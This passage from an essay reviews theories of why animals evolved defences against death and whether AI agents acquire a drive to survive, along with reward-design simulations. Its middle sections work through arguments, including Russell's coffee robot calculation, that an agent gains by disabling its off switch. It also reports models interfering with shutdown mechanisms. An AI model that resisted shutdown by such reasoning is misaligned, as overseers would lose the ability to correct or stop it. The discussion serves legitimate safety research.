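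In *Why Do So Many People Want to Die?*, published in Sapiens, the psychologist Humphrey argues that people can learn only by deduction that death ends experience. He supposes that they first did so about 100,000 years ago. In his account, this gave people who dreaded the end of experience a new reason to stay alive, but to people in despair it could seem like a reason to die.

In *Mental disorders may prevent, not cause, suicide*, Swanepoel and Soper (2025) describe the "pain–brain" theory. Pain evolved to make animals act to end it. This usually helps an animal that cannot foresee death to survive, because escaping pain means escaping injury. A mind that can imagine its own death may see another way for pain to stop, so an aversion that evolved to protect life can endanger it. They argue that humans could have survived gaining this ability only if selection had also given them new defences.

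They describe several layers of defence. The first keeps most people fairly happy and hopeful most of the time, so that they seldom think of suicide. Culture, including religious beliefs, can help too. They propose that if someone suffers for a long time, a last layer takes over and appears as symptoms of mental illness, such as depression, which saps the energy a person would need to act on suicidal thoughts. They still recommend treating depression, along with the distress behind it.

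If the theory is right, better reasoning could increase an animal's need for built-in protection and change the kind it needs. Aversions to particular dangers, such as a fear of snakes, would not be enough for an animal that can think about death in general. It might need a desire to live as an end in itself, or some other motive that held up when life seemed to bring only pain.

In *Evolution and suicide* (2024), the psychiatrists Abed and St John-Smith consider this the most persuasive evolutionary theory of suicide, and say that many evolutionists would accept its first steps. The theory would explain why suicide is extremely rare before the age of ten and absent among people with severe intellectual disabilities. These facts support the claim that the risk depends on certain mental abilities, but they don't show that selection responded with special defences. Most people may stay alive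 simply because they care about other people, have plans and expect to feel better.

Abed and St John-Smith are much more doubtful that mental disorders are among the defences. Worldwide, more than twice as many men as women die by suicide. If severe disorders protected people from suicide, they should be more common in women, but they are about equally common in both sexes or more common in men. The theory also predicts more mental illness of many kinds among people with severe long-term physical pain. These patients do have more anxiety and depression, but Abed and St John-Smith know of no evidence that they have more psychotic illness. Mild depression also takes away hope, which is supposed to be the first defence, while leaving much of a person's energy intact.

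Many species may have the minimal concept of death that Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró describe, but to be at risk of suicide, an animal would also need to apply that concept to itself, see that death would end its pain, and know how to kill itself. Soper and Shackelford think other animals are unlikely to have evolved this combination unless they, like humans, also evolved defences. If so, a basic understanding of death poses little danger to an animal that can't reason much further.

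The danger may be greatest at an intermediate stage of reasoning, when someone can foresee death but not their own recovery. Humphrey observes that most of the young people who die by suicide would probably have got over their hurt and gone on to live well. Foreseeing that recovery would have given them a strong reason to live, so reasoning that improved beyond this stage could make people safer. Even someone who usually reasons well may find recovery hard to imagine while in intense pain, and a built-in desire to live could protect them until the pain eased.

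The protection need not all be genetic. In *The Evolution of Suicide* (2018), Soper notes that Humphrey expects the defences to be mainly cultural, though Soper himself thinks many evolved. Other people can also help someone in a crisis. Swanepoel and Soper recommend keeping dangerous items out of the person's reach, which gives the crisis time to pass.

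## Since 2008: the argument over whether a reasoning machine needs a survival drive

People who lack pain or fear still have other built-in aversions, but engineers could build a machine with none. In March 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro told a conference in Memphis that an intelligent machine with a goal would try to stay on anyway. His example, in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot whose only goal was to play chess. It couldn't play while it was off, so it would try hard to stop anyone turning it off, even though nobody had programmed it to be afraid. Omohundro thought almost any goal would lead a machine to do this. He called this and similar tendencies, such as acquiring resources, "basic AI drives".

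Bostrom made much the same argument in 2012 but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that people feel and sometimes resist. Most adults have good reasons to file a tax return, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom also expected that intelligent aliens would have evolved motives to do with food, injury and predators, whereas an artificial mind need not care about these things for their own sake. The argument therefore predicts that machines will work out that they need to survive, like the reasoning gazelle, not that they will have a survival instinct.

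### Fetching the coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known example in "Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?" (*Scientific American*, 2016). A robot built only to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. Russell stressed that this incentive to keep existing is not innate and that nobody has to program it in.

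Suppose the robot assigns a value of 1 to delivered coffee and 0 to everything else. It has a 95% chance of delivering the coffee if it stays on and no chance if it is switched off. It estimates a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. The chance of delivery is therefore 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, if it leaves the switch alone, and 95% if it disables the switch first.

More generally, let *r* be the chance that the coffee arrives if the robot keeps running, *o* the chance that it arrives if the robot is off, and *s* the chance that someone will use the switch. Leaving the switch alone gives a chance of (1 − *s*)*r* + *so*, and disabling it gives *r*. By disabling it, the robot therefore gains

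*s*(*r* − *o*)

In the example this is 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.095. The robot should disable the switch unless the time and effort of doing so would lower the chance of coffee by more than that.

### What the argument needs

The robot has a reason to stay on only while *r* is greater than *o*. Once the coffee has arrived, both are 1 and the gain is 0. If a second robot would take over and succeed 90% of the time, the gain falls from 0.095 to 0.005, and even a slight inconvenience would outweigh it.

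A machine can sometimes serve its goal better by shutting down. If a coffee-fetching robot's charger keeps tripping the kitchen fuse, the coffee may be more likely to arrive with the robot off. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of two AIs with the same goals, where the weaker one might best serve those goals by destroying itself and leaving the stronger one in control.

*No coffee if dead*, a short definition of Russell's argument, specifies that the agent must also understand that the coffee won't arrive if it isn't running. A robot that can plan only a few steps ahead might miss this, much as the simulated bird missed worms that were too far away.

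Even then, the robot might not resist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an incentive to continue leads to resistance only if the system can affect the interruption and tends to do so. The robot may also have other goals, and according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), survival may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together. If the coffee robot also valued leaving its switch alone at 0.2, this would outweigh the gain of 0.095.

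Researchers disagree about how many goals meet these conditions. Alex Turner, who doubted that genes could encode a fear of death, proved that in a large class of decision problems, most reward functions make it best to keep one's options open, which shutdown usually prevents. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow instead considers an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires about how the world might go. Gallow finds that such an agent would be no more likely than not to choose survival, since it might prefer a world in which it was off.

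Both results depend on counting possible goals, but designers don't choose goals at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to Turner's argument on similar grounds, arguing that what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values is little evidence of how that agent will behave. For a robot with a known errand, the values of *r* and *o* are more informative.

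### An ideal agent that may prefer to die

An agent that looks far into the future can also prefer to stop existing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied idealised agents that maximise expected future reward. They defined death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations or rewards and can take no more actions. They proved that these idealised agents treat death exactly like a state in which every future reward is 0.

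The agent's attitude to death therefore depends on whether its other rewards are above or below 0. Suppose it expects three more rewards of 0.6 if it continues. Continuing is worth 1.8 and dying is worth 0, so it continues. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, it expects three rewards of −0.4. Continuing is now worth −1.2 and dying is still worth 0, so it prefers to die.

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but it does here because the value of death stays at 0. Martin and colleagues proved the general result for an agent that knows exactly how its world works. The agent avoids certain immediate death if its rewards are never negative and some action offers a positive expected reward. It seeks such a death if its rewards are always negative. Designers could prevent this reversal by giving death an explicit reward that shifted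 by the same amount as the others. If they set that reward far below the others, the agent would have something close to a built-in aversion to death.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device by leading an agent to destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers a similar design and warns that the system might make major changes to the world so that nothing could interfere with its shutdown, which would give it a reason to stay on until it had made them.

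Martin and colleagues also studied AIXI, a mathematical model of a learner that considers every environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run it. AIXI starts without information about how dangerous its world is, and each time it survives a risk, it assigns a higher probability to there having been no risk. Suppose an agent starts by assigning equal probability to a safe world and to one where each step carries a 10% chance of death. After surviving ten steps, it will put the probability of the dangerous world at about 26%, and after thirty, at about 4%, even if the danger is real.

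AIXI is like the gazelle that has walked past lions without being attacked, except that AIXI makes no errors of reasoning. Only its own death could prove it wrong. It doesn't become sure that every action is safe, since it may still believe that stepping off a cliff, which it has never done, would kill it.

### Machines that never evolved

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that people worry about machines taking over because they confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. They wrote that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve one, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

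In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro lists this objection, "only applies to evolved systems", among the complaints about his argument. He replies that the argument applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees and companies.

When LeCun shared the article online, Russell answered with a simplified decision problem. A robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes Russell as saying that this required "no built-in survival instinct, nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

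LeCun replied that once the robot had brought the coffee, it would no longer try to preserve itself, and someone could turn it off. He also said that designers would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that they could correct the goal when problems appeared. If a machine did go wrong, he said, a second machine built for the purpose could defeat it. Zador doubted that attacking people would be the best plan, since they might retaliate, and said an all-powerful robot could simply put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

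By this point LeCun no longer denied that the robot would have a reason to protect itself. His remark about the delivered coffee accurately describes an instrumental desire. He and Russell mainly disagreed about whether designers would notice bad goals and fix them in time. Russell's counterexample was LeCun's employer, Facebook, which by LeCun's own account had stopped maximising clicks only after problems emerged. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

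LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones. If that were wrong, he asked, why don't orangutans try to dominate each other? But this example is poor evidence about the survival drive, because an animal can avoid being killed without seeking power. Instrumental desires can also be strong. If only the robot can bring the coffee, keeping itself running is worth almost as much to it as the coffee.

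*Fetch The Coffee!* offers LeCun a better defence. A simple machine that can only carry cups can't harm anyone who tries to switch it off. A general-purpose servant could, but it would also have to understand what people mean by "fetch the coffee", including that they want it hot and delivered without a long detour. A machine that understood this would probably also understand that they don't want anyone killed. A reader replied below the essay that understanding a request doesn't ensure that the machine's goal is to do what the person meant. That is correct, but the essay still gives a reason to doubt that a capable servant would take every instruction as literally as Russell's robot.

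### Boudry's restatement

The philosopher Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development resembles the breeding of domestic animals more than natural selection in the wild. They explicitly left aside Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument, which Boudry took up in 2026 in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, published by Human Progress.

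Boudry thinks the argument treats a machine's goals too much like an animal's. Animals' goals persist from one situation to the next because staying alive was necessary for nearly everything selection favoured. A chess program's goal is confined to one game, and no chess program resists being unplugged just before checkmate. This example is compatible with Omohundro's argument, because his robot could act in the world and foresee the results, whereas an ordinary chess program considers only chess moves. The example shows that a machine can be very good at a task without meeting the conditions of the argument.

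For more general machines, Boudry recommends goals that apply only while the machine is running and are always subject to new instructions. He would also set the machine's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way. This might not be enough, because if the coffee robot would get zero reward when off anyway, it loses nothing by resisting and stands to gain if there is any chance that nobody will notice. For an agent whose other rewards are negative, zero would be an improvement.

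In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues propose making the robot unsure of what its user wants. Suppose it thinks coffee is equally likely to be worth 10 to her or, if she is trying to sleep, −6. Delivering it regardless is worth 2 on average. If the robot shows her what it is about to do and leaves the switch working, she will stop it only when she doesn't want coffee, which raises the average to 5. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, however, leaving it working would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to disable it. The robot also has less reason to leave the switch alone as it becomes more certain of what she wants.

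Readers of the Human Progress newsletter challenged Boudry's claim that current language models are indifferent to shutdown. One cited experiments in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Boudry replied that the same models complied when the wording changed, which suggested role-play rather than a stable drive to survive. The reader agreed that the models had no stable drive, but said this didn't mean they were always indifferent. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) likewise attributes such behaviour to the pursuit of goals rather than to a survival instinct.

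Omohundro's argument predicts that a system's wish to continue will vary with the situation, so variation alone doesn't count against it. The cause of the variation matters. If a model resists shutdown only while its task is unfinished, that suggests an instrumental desire. If its behaviour changes when the wording changes but the task and instructions stay the same, role-play is a better explanation.

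Boudry also described an intelligent drone ordered to find a target and blow itself up. He said it would have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone programmed one. Another reader replied that the drone would preserve itself until it reached the target, because otherwise it could not carry out its orders. Both claims can be true, because the drone has no terminal desire to survive but has an instrumental reason to avoid being shot down on the way. Boudry then denied that such a drone wants to preserve itself, arguing that it merely follows a strategy, but this is a disagreement about what counts as wanting.

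Boudry accepts that machines would come to resist shutdown if they competed and reproduced without human control, and that a machine able to take over the world would need long-term plans and self-preservation. But he denies that greater intelligence alone would produce these. Bostrom could agree, since on his account an agent also needs a suitable goal.

### Telling the two desires apart

*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) formally defines two kinds of agent. The intrinsic kind maximises its expected time in existence, with later time usually counting for less. The instrumental kind maximises its expected reward, with later reward usually counting for less, and survives because this helps it collect more. The two can behave identically as long as survival brings reward.

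They should behave differently once it doesn't. Suppose a second coffee robot also places a value *k* on running for its own sake. It gains *s*(*r* − *o* + *k*) by disabling its switch. The table compares the two robots when *s* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.2.

| Situation | *r* | *o* | Gain if it wants only coffee | Gain if it also wants to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can bring the coffee | 0.95 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.115 |
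| Another robot would take over | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| The coffee has arrived | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Its charger keeps tripping the fuse | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.060 | −0.040 |

The third row clearly distinguishes the robots, but the first hardly does. When the charger trips the fuse, both robots do better with the switch working, because a stronger desire can still outweigh a terminal one. Experimenters can't temporarily satisfy an animal's desire to stay alive, but they can finish a machine's task and see whether it still resists.

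This test works only if the task is finished. A robot that expects another order tomorrow has a reason to stay on tonight, so LeCun's remark is true only of a robot that cares about a single cup. A machine with the goal of calculating ever more digits of pi would never reach the third row, and its instrumental desire to continue might never go away. *Existential Indifference* (2026) warns that such a desire could be robust enough to work like a terminal one. It considers forbidding a machine to factor its own survival into its plans, but acknowledges that a capable machine might reintroduce survival under another name, such as "task continuity".

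A false belief can remove an instrumental desire to live, which is a weakness in a gazelle. But people who want to be able to switch a machine off may welcome a desire that responds to beliefs. If they tell a robot fetching coffee that another robot will bring the coffee instead, and it believes them, it has almost no reason left to resist being switched off. This would not work on a robot with a terminal desire to keep running.

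Learning could blur the difference, as it may have done for Tom, who kept running after he gave up on the Olympics. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that confuses reward with value, so it gets credit for reaching situations that are merely useful. If people want it to shut down, each step towards shutdown is useful and earns credit. The agent may then stay on to keep earning credit for getting ready to stop. The paper describes this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. Strictly speaking, staying on would still be a means of earning credit, though its designers never intended to give that credit, and the agent would still have a reason to continue after finishing its original task.

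## Since 2009: experiments on which rewards a limited agent should have

The designers of an artificial agent choose its rewards, which need not match their own aims. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked which rewards would make an agent most successful by its designer's standard. If the best rewards always matched the designer's aims, an agent would never do better by wanting a means to those aims, such as water or its own survival, for its own sake. The first simulation of agents with evolved goals dates from 1991.

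### Creatures with inherited goals

David Ackley and Michael Littman put simulated creatures on a grid with plants to eat, predators to avoid and trees to hide in. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, explain that each creature had two small neural networks. One rated how good the current situation was. The creature inherited this network and could not change it, so the network worked as a reward function. The other network chose which way to move and changed with experience. If a move led to a higher-rated situation, the creature became more likely to make that move again.

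In Ackley and Littman's simulation, creatures that ran out of energy or met a predator died, and those with plenty of energy reproduced, passing on their genes with small mutations. Ackley and Littman did not score the creatures to decide which would reproduce. A creature that inherited a high rating for predators would have learned to approach them and would probably have left no offspring.

Populations that both learned and evolved survived longest. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. The inherited goals also seemed to matter less over time. In early generations, the genes for liking to be near food hardly varied, because a creature without them would not have learned to approach food. Later, creatures approached food from birth, and these genes began to vary. Schulz expects a fixed belief to be a step towards evolving a reflex,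 and here an inherited desire may have been such a step. Mitchell and Forrest warn that nobody had fully analysed this effect or measured its strength.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation because the original paper gave few of its settings and no statistical tests. They ran 4,000 trials of each kind of population and stopped any trial that reached 2,000 steps. On average, populations that both learned and evolved lasted 1,075 steps, and those that only learned lasted 1,015. Those that only evolved lasted 837, fewer than the 864 for creatures that moved at random.

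The original ranking therefore held up, but adding evolution to learning increased survival by only about 6%, perhaps because two thousand steps are too few for evolution to have much effect. Changing how the creatures represented their choices made more difference. Creatures that used a short list of adjustable if-then rules lasted 1,149 steps with learning alone, longer than those with a neural network lasted with both learning and evolution.

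### Searching for the best reward function

Ackley and Littman let goals evolve without defining what would make one set of goals better than another. Singh, Lewis and Barto supplied a definition. It starts with a particular learner, a range of environments it might find itself in, and a fitness function *F*, which gives a score to the learner's whole life. For each possible reward function *r*, the learner lives many lives in different environments, using *r* to learn. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average score:

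*r*\* = arg max over *r* of E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *h* is the history of one life. The learner responds only to *r* and never receives the score *F*, just as a gazelle never receives a count of its descendants.

This involves two searches, one inside the other. During its life, the learner looks for ways to get more reward. Across many lives, evolution or a designer looks for rewards that lead to higher scores. The outer search can pick up facts that hold in every environment, such as the importance of food, while each learner has to find out for itself where the food is.

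One candidate is the reward function that copies fitness. Since it is always one of the options, the best reward function can never do worse. Singh and colleagues tested whether another could do better, using an agent that needed water in order to eat.

The agent lived on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. Its score went up by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to the score, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Drinking here resembles survival in an animal's life, because each contributes only by making other successes possible.

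Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on agents that lived for 75,000 steps. Some beat the best function that copied fitness, and all of those penalized thirst. The best gave the hungry agent −0.05 when it was also thirsty and −0.01 when it was not, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a lot, because an agent that got too much reward for not being thirsty spent so much time drinking that it did not eat enough.

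An agent rewarded only for eating could still have learned that it needed water, since it could eat only after drinking. The built-in penalty helped by giving the agent a reason to look for water before it had learned this. Singh and colleagues note in their longer account of the work that with a long enough life, an unchanging environment and a suitable learning method, a reward that copied fitness would eventually have been good enough. But real lives are short, and a learner may not survive its early mistakes.

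A second experiment let agents learn a skill before it became useful. The agent's world contained two boxes, which could hold food that escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so an agent rewarded only for eating had nothing to learn from in that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less when a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Agents with this reward learned to find and open boxes while they were still empty, and began eating as soon as food appeared.

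A reward function can also prepare an animal for dangers that have not yet hurt it. A gazelle, for example, has to be ready to run before it meets its first lion, and its reward function can make it practise or take precautions.

### Rewards that act like beliefs

Designers can also give a learner hints that leave its goals unchanged. They assign a number Φ(*s*) to each state *s* according to how promising it looks. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it gets an extra reward of

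γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ were exactly 1, an agent that walked from a rock to a tree and back would gain as much in one direction as it lost in the other. It could never profit from the hints alone, so the best way to behave stays the same. AI researchers call these "shaping rewards".

Eric Wiewiora proved that for a common type of learner, adding shaping rewards has the same effect as starting it with different expectations, which experience gradually replaces. A shaping reward therefore works like an inherited belief, whereas the penalty for thirst works like an inherited terminal desire. If a gazelle inherited only an expectation that lions were bad, a series of harmless encounters could erase that expectation, and the next lion could still kill the gazelle.

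Shaping rewards have another drawback, which Singh and colleagues consider more basic. These rewards don't change which behaviour is best, but a limited agent may be unable to achieve it. The agent may then need rewards that steer it towards behaviour it can achieve.

*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to larger problems. Its program blends the designer's main reward with extra rewards the designer thinks might help, and scores each blend only by how much of the main reward the agent then receives. If an extra reward is misleading, the program can reduce its weight to zero. The right blend can also compensate for some flaws in the agent's learning algorithm.

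The program favours blends that work even when the agent gives little weight to the distant future. Such blends have to reward a good action almost at once. Fear similarly makes a lion's approach feel bad to a gazelle immediately, so the gazelle does not have to consider the calves it would fail to raise next year if it were killed.

### How far ahead a bird can plan

In 2010, Sorg and colleagues used their worm-hunting bird to investigate how the best reward depends on an agent's limits. The bird's grid has three dead-end corridors, each three squares long, with a worm at the right-hand end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

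In the first experiment, the bird could see where the worm was but could plan only a fixed number of moves ahead, from 0 to 9. Its reward function was

*a* × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + *b* × (1 − 1/*c*)

where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second part rewards it for doing something it has not done recently. It is 0 for an action the bird took one step ago, 0.5 for one it took two steps ago and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best values of *a* and *b* separately for each planning depth, and compared the results with a bird rewarded only for worms.

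At depth 0 the bird did not plan, so it moved at random whatever its rewards were. At depth 8 or more it could always find a route to the worm, and no reward function did better than one that rewarded only worms. At depths in between, the extra reward helped a great deal. Some birds with it did at least as well as birds that could plan two moves further but were rewarded only for worms.

When no worm is close enough to plan a route to, a bird rewarded only for worms wanders at random, often back to where it has just been. A bird that is also rewarded for novelty searches the corridors more systematically and eventually gets close enough to a worm to plan a route to it.

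Sorg and colleagues expect other kinds of limit to produce the same pattern, with extra rewards most useful to agents of middling ability, because a very limited agent cannot use them and an unlimited one does not need them. In their last experiment, a learner had to swing a two-jointed arm so that its tip rose above a line. They varied how finely the learner could represent the arm's position and speed, and found that an extra reward for the height of the tip helped at every level of detail except the coarsest. The benefit did not disappear at the finest level they tested, so the experiment supports only the prediction about very limited agents.

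An agent too simple to benefit from a better reward can still benefit from other built-in protection. A bird that moves at random would gain nothing from disliking hawks, but a reflex to dive for cover would help it a lot.

### Unlimited planning with a faulty model

The other bird experiments removed the limit on planning and instead made the bird's understanding of its world worse. In the second, the bird saw the worm only when it was on the same square, and it kept no record of which corridors it had already checked.

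A bird with these limits that was rewarded only for worms ate 0.0000086 worms per step, or fewer than two in 200,000 steps. A bird that moved at random, without planning, ate about 1,200 in the same time. The first bird planned well, but from false beliefs. It got stuck because it kept expecting food where it had found food before, but each new worm was at the end of a different corridor.

With the best internal reward, the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step. It still had the same false beliefs, but it kept moving because the reward put a weight of 0.989 on novelty and only 0.147 on eating. An unbounded bird, which remembered where it had looked and used this in its plans, ate 0.1153 worms per step. The limited bird with the best reward ate about 65% as much.

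In the third experiment, a dark room covered two squares in the middle of the grid, and the bird could not tell them apart. A longer route went around the room, but a bird rewarded only for worms kept going in and out on the same side, because it expected to sometimes come out on the other. In the fourth, a fan blew the bird away from the worm. In the bird's model, the worm's position had no effect on how the bird moved, so it kept trying to push through the wind instead of taking the longer way round.

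The best reward function for these worlds made it strongly unpleasant for the bird to be where its predictions had recently been wrong, so the bird avoided the dark room and the fan. The function also gave a small reward for actions the bird had rarely tried. Without that reward, the bird might never have gathered enough experience to make predictions.

The table shows worms eaten per step. The last column compares the first row with the unbounded bird, and the other two rows with the best bird that takes the long way round.

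| World | Random moves | Rewarded only for worms | Best internal reward | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worms | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The aversion also helped in a different world. When Sorg and colleagues gave birds in the windy world the reward function that was best for the dark room, the birds ate 0.0782 worms per step, almost as many as with the reward designed for the wind. Evolution mostly seems to have produced aversions to particular dangers, but this general aversion helped with two quite different problems. It could be general because an agent can detect its failed predictions as they happen, while it has no comparable way to detect its own death.

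Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from goals that differ from its designer's, and that the need for such goals therefore shrinks as designers become able to build less limited agents. Samuelson and Swinkels had reached a similar conclusion about animals that fully understand their world. But in the experiments with hidden worms, darkness and wind, removing the limit on planning did not help a bird that misunderstood its surroundings, which shows that the need disappears only when all the relevant limits are removed.

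None of the rewards that helped these birds was for staying alive. The birds could not die, so such a reward would have served no purpose.

### Prey that evolved fear, and prey that did not

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulated a world where agents' rewards evolved. Round prey moved about a walled square eating food, while predators 1.4 times as wide hunted them. An agent died if it was eaten or ran out of energy, and could also die of old age. Agents with enough energy had offspring.

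The reward that a prey agent received at each step was

*w*₁ × (food eaten) + 0.01 × *w*₂ × (effort) + 0.1 × *w*₃ × (closeness of the nearest prey) + 0.1 × *w*₄ × (closeness of the nearest predator)

Closeness was 1 if the other agent was in view and touching it, and 0 if no such agent was in view. If *w*₄ was −20, for example, a predator at a closeness of 0.5 gave the prey a reward of −1 at every step. If *w*₄ was positive, the prey was rewarded for seeing predators.

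Offspring inherited these four weights with random changes, but nothing their parents had learned. Each newborn started with a random neural network and had to learn how to behave from its rewards. The first agents' weights were close to 0, so they had almost no likes or dislikes.

Kanagawa and Doya ran this world five times for 10.24 million steps each, or about 500 generations of prey. In three runs, most prey evolved to find the sight of predators unpleasant. In the other two, most evolved to like it.

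The prey that liked predators had also evolved a strong liking for one another. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had partly replaced each prey's need to avoid predators on its own. In one run, the prey's family tree split into two branches about halfway through. Members of one branch kept to larger groups and mostly liked predators, while members of the other were more often alone and turned away more sharply when a predator was close. The fearful branch became the larger only between 8 and 9 million steps. All five runs contained both kinds of prey, so running the other four for longer might also have changed which kind was more common in them.

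Kanagawa and Doya then varied how easily predators could catch prey by changing the size of the predators' mouths. Against predators with larger mouths, prey evolved stronger fear, a stronger liking for other prey, and a weaker reward for food. This is the study's clearest evidence that more dangerous predators lead prey to evolve more fear.

The predators' reward for eating also evolved, and its strength depended on more than how much they needed food. Predators with small mouths, which struggled to catch prey, evolved a large reward for eating. Those with large mouths evolved a negative one in most runs, although they needed food just as much. Kanagawa and Doya think the negative reward may have stopped them from eating so many prey that both populations collapsed. In one run, large-mouthed predators with a high reward for eating went extinct soon after the number of prey fell suddenly.

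Extra food for the prey led to more predators and fewer prey, and most prey in this richer world liked predators. With less food than usual, the average number of predators fell from about 23 to 18, and the prey's fear hardly changed. The number of predators cannot explain these results by itself, since fear was least common where predators were most numerous. Kanagawa and Doya also needed 13 runs of the richest world to get five usable ones, because populations kept dying out. If the prey's feelings about predators affected which populations died out, those five runs could be misleading.

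### Why the prey did not fear pitfalls

In a final set of runs, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls. An agent that touched one lost 10 units of energy, a serious loss when it needed between 20 and 30 to reproduce. But agents that were good at finding food could survive a collision, and some survived three or four. In all five runs where the population lasted, the agents evolved to like the sight of pitfalls.

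Food had built up around the pitfalls, probably because agents ate it less often there, so agents could get food by approaching a pitfall, but at some risk. Many agents died near pitfalls. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that fear evolves more readily in response to predators because predators move, kill and multiply. But their comparison changed all three at once, and the food alone might explain why the agents were attracted to pitfalls. Making the pitfalls deadly, or keeping food away from them, would help to separate the explanations.

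These agents could survive a collision with a pitfall, but they had no direct way to learn to avoid the next one, because their reward function contained nothing for lost energy. Like the children in Pakistan who broke bones without noticing, they felt no pain. If the agents had been able to inherit an aversion to losing energy, they might have learned to take food from the edge of a pitfall without falling in.

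The evolved fear of predators was also narrower than a fear of death. Prey could see other agents only within a 120-degree arc in front of them. They could feel contact on any side, but they were averse only to seeing a predator, so they could end the unpleasantness by turning their backs. This worked well enough because an agent that turns away and keeps moving is usually escaping.

These runs do not show that fear is better than the alternatives, because the prey had few alternatives. The prey could not inherit a reflex, as Ackley and Littman's creatures could, and they could not learn from one another's deaths or reason about their own. Being eaten brought no penalty and ended their learning. Apart from a general tendency to keep moving or stay in groups, only an inherited dislike of predators could make them learn to avoid being eaten.

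### Adding death to the bird's world

None of the experiments put an agent that could plan in a world where it could die. The bird's world is simple enough that we can work out roughly what would happen if it contained something deadly. Suppose one square holds a trap that kills any bird that steps on it, and a dead bird gets no more rewards.

A bird that knows about the trap and can plan all the way to a worm needs no aversion to the trap. It will avoid the trap anyway, because if it died it would not get the worm. The reasoning gazelle is in the same situation, and this fits the conjecture that unlimited agents do not need extra rewards.

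A bird that can plan only three moves ahead will often find no worm in any of its plans. Every move, including stepping on the trap, then seems to be worth 0. The bird chooses at random between equally good moves, so it may well kill itself, even though it knows that the trap is deadly and wants to eat worms for as long as it can. Even the slightest aversion to the trap would make it choose another move.

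A bird that plans eight moves ahead is unbounded only because its world has nine squares and nothing in it but worms. An animal might have to foresee years of feeding, mating and raising young to see everything it would lose by dying. An agent could plan far better than any animal and still have only middling ability in a world as large as the real one. But it might not need to foresee much. If it can see one thing it wants that dying would prevent, it has a reason to avoid the trap, although a nearer reward might outweigh that reason.

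Planning ahead does not protect a bird that does not know about the trap. Sorg's birds learn what their actions do only by trying them, and they assume that an untried move will leave them where they are. Early in life, before finding a route to a worm, even the best planner would move at random and might step on the trap. The reward for novelty, which helped the birds in a safe world, would make this more likely, because the trap would be the one square the bird had never visited. To survive, the bird would need either an inherited aversion to the trap or information about it that did not come from its own experience.

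## Since 2016: which of evolution's reasons apply to trained systems

When a simulated bird steps on a deadly trap and dies, a program can restart it with what it has learned. Many AI systems learn this way, so the most obvious reason for built-in fear, that a dead animal learns nothing, may not apply to them. But limited foresight, slow reasoning and missing knowledge may still make built-in aversions useful to some trained systems.

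### When a failed attempt can teach

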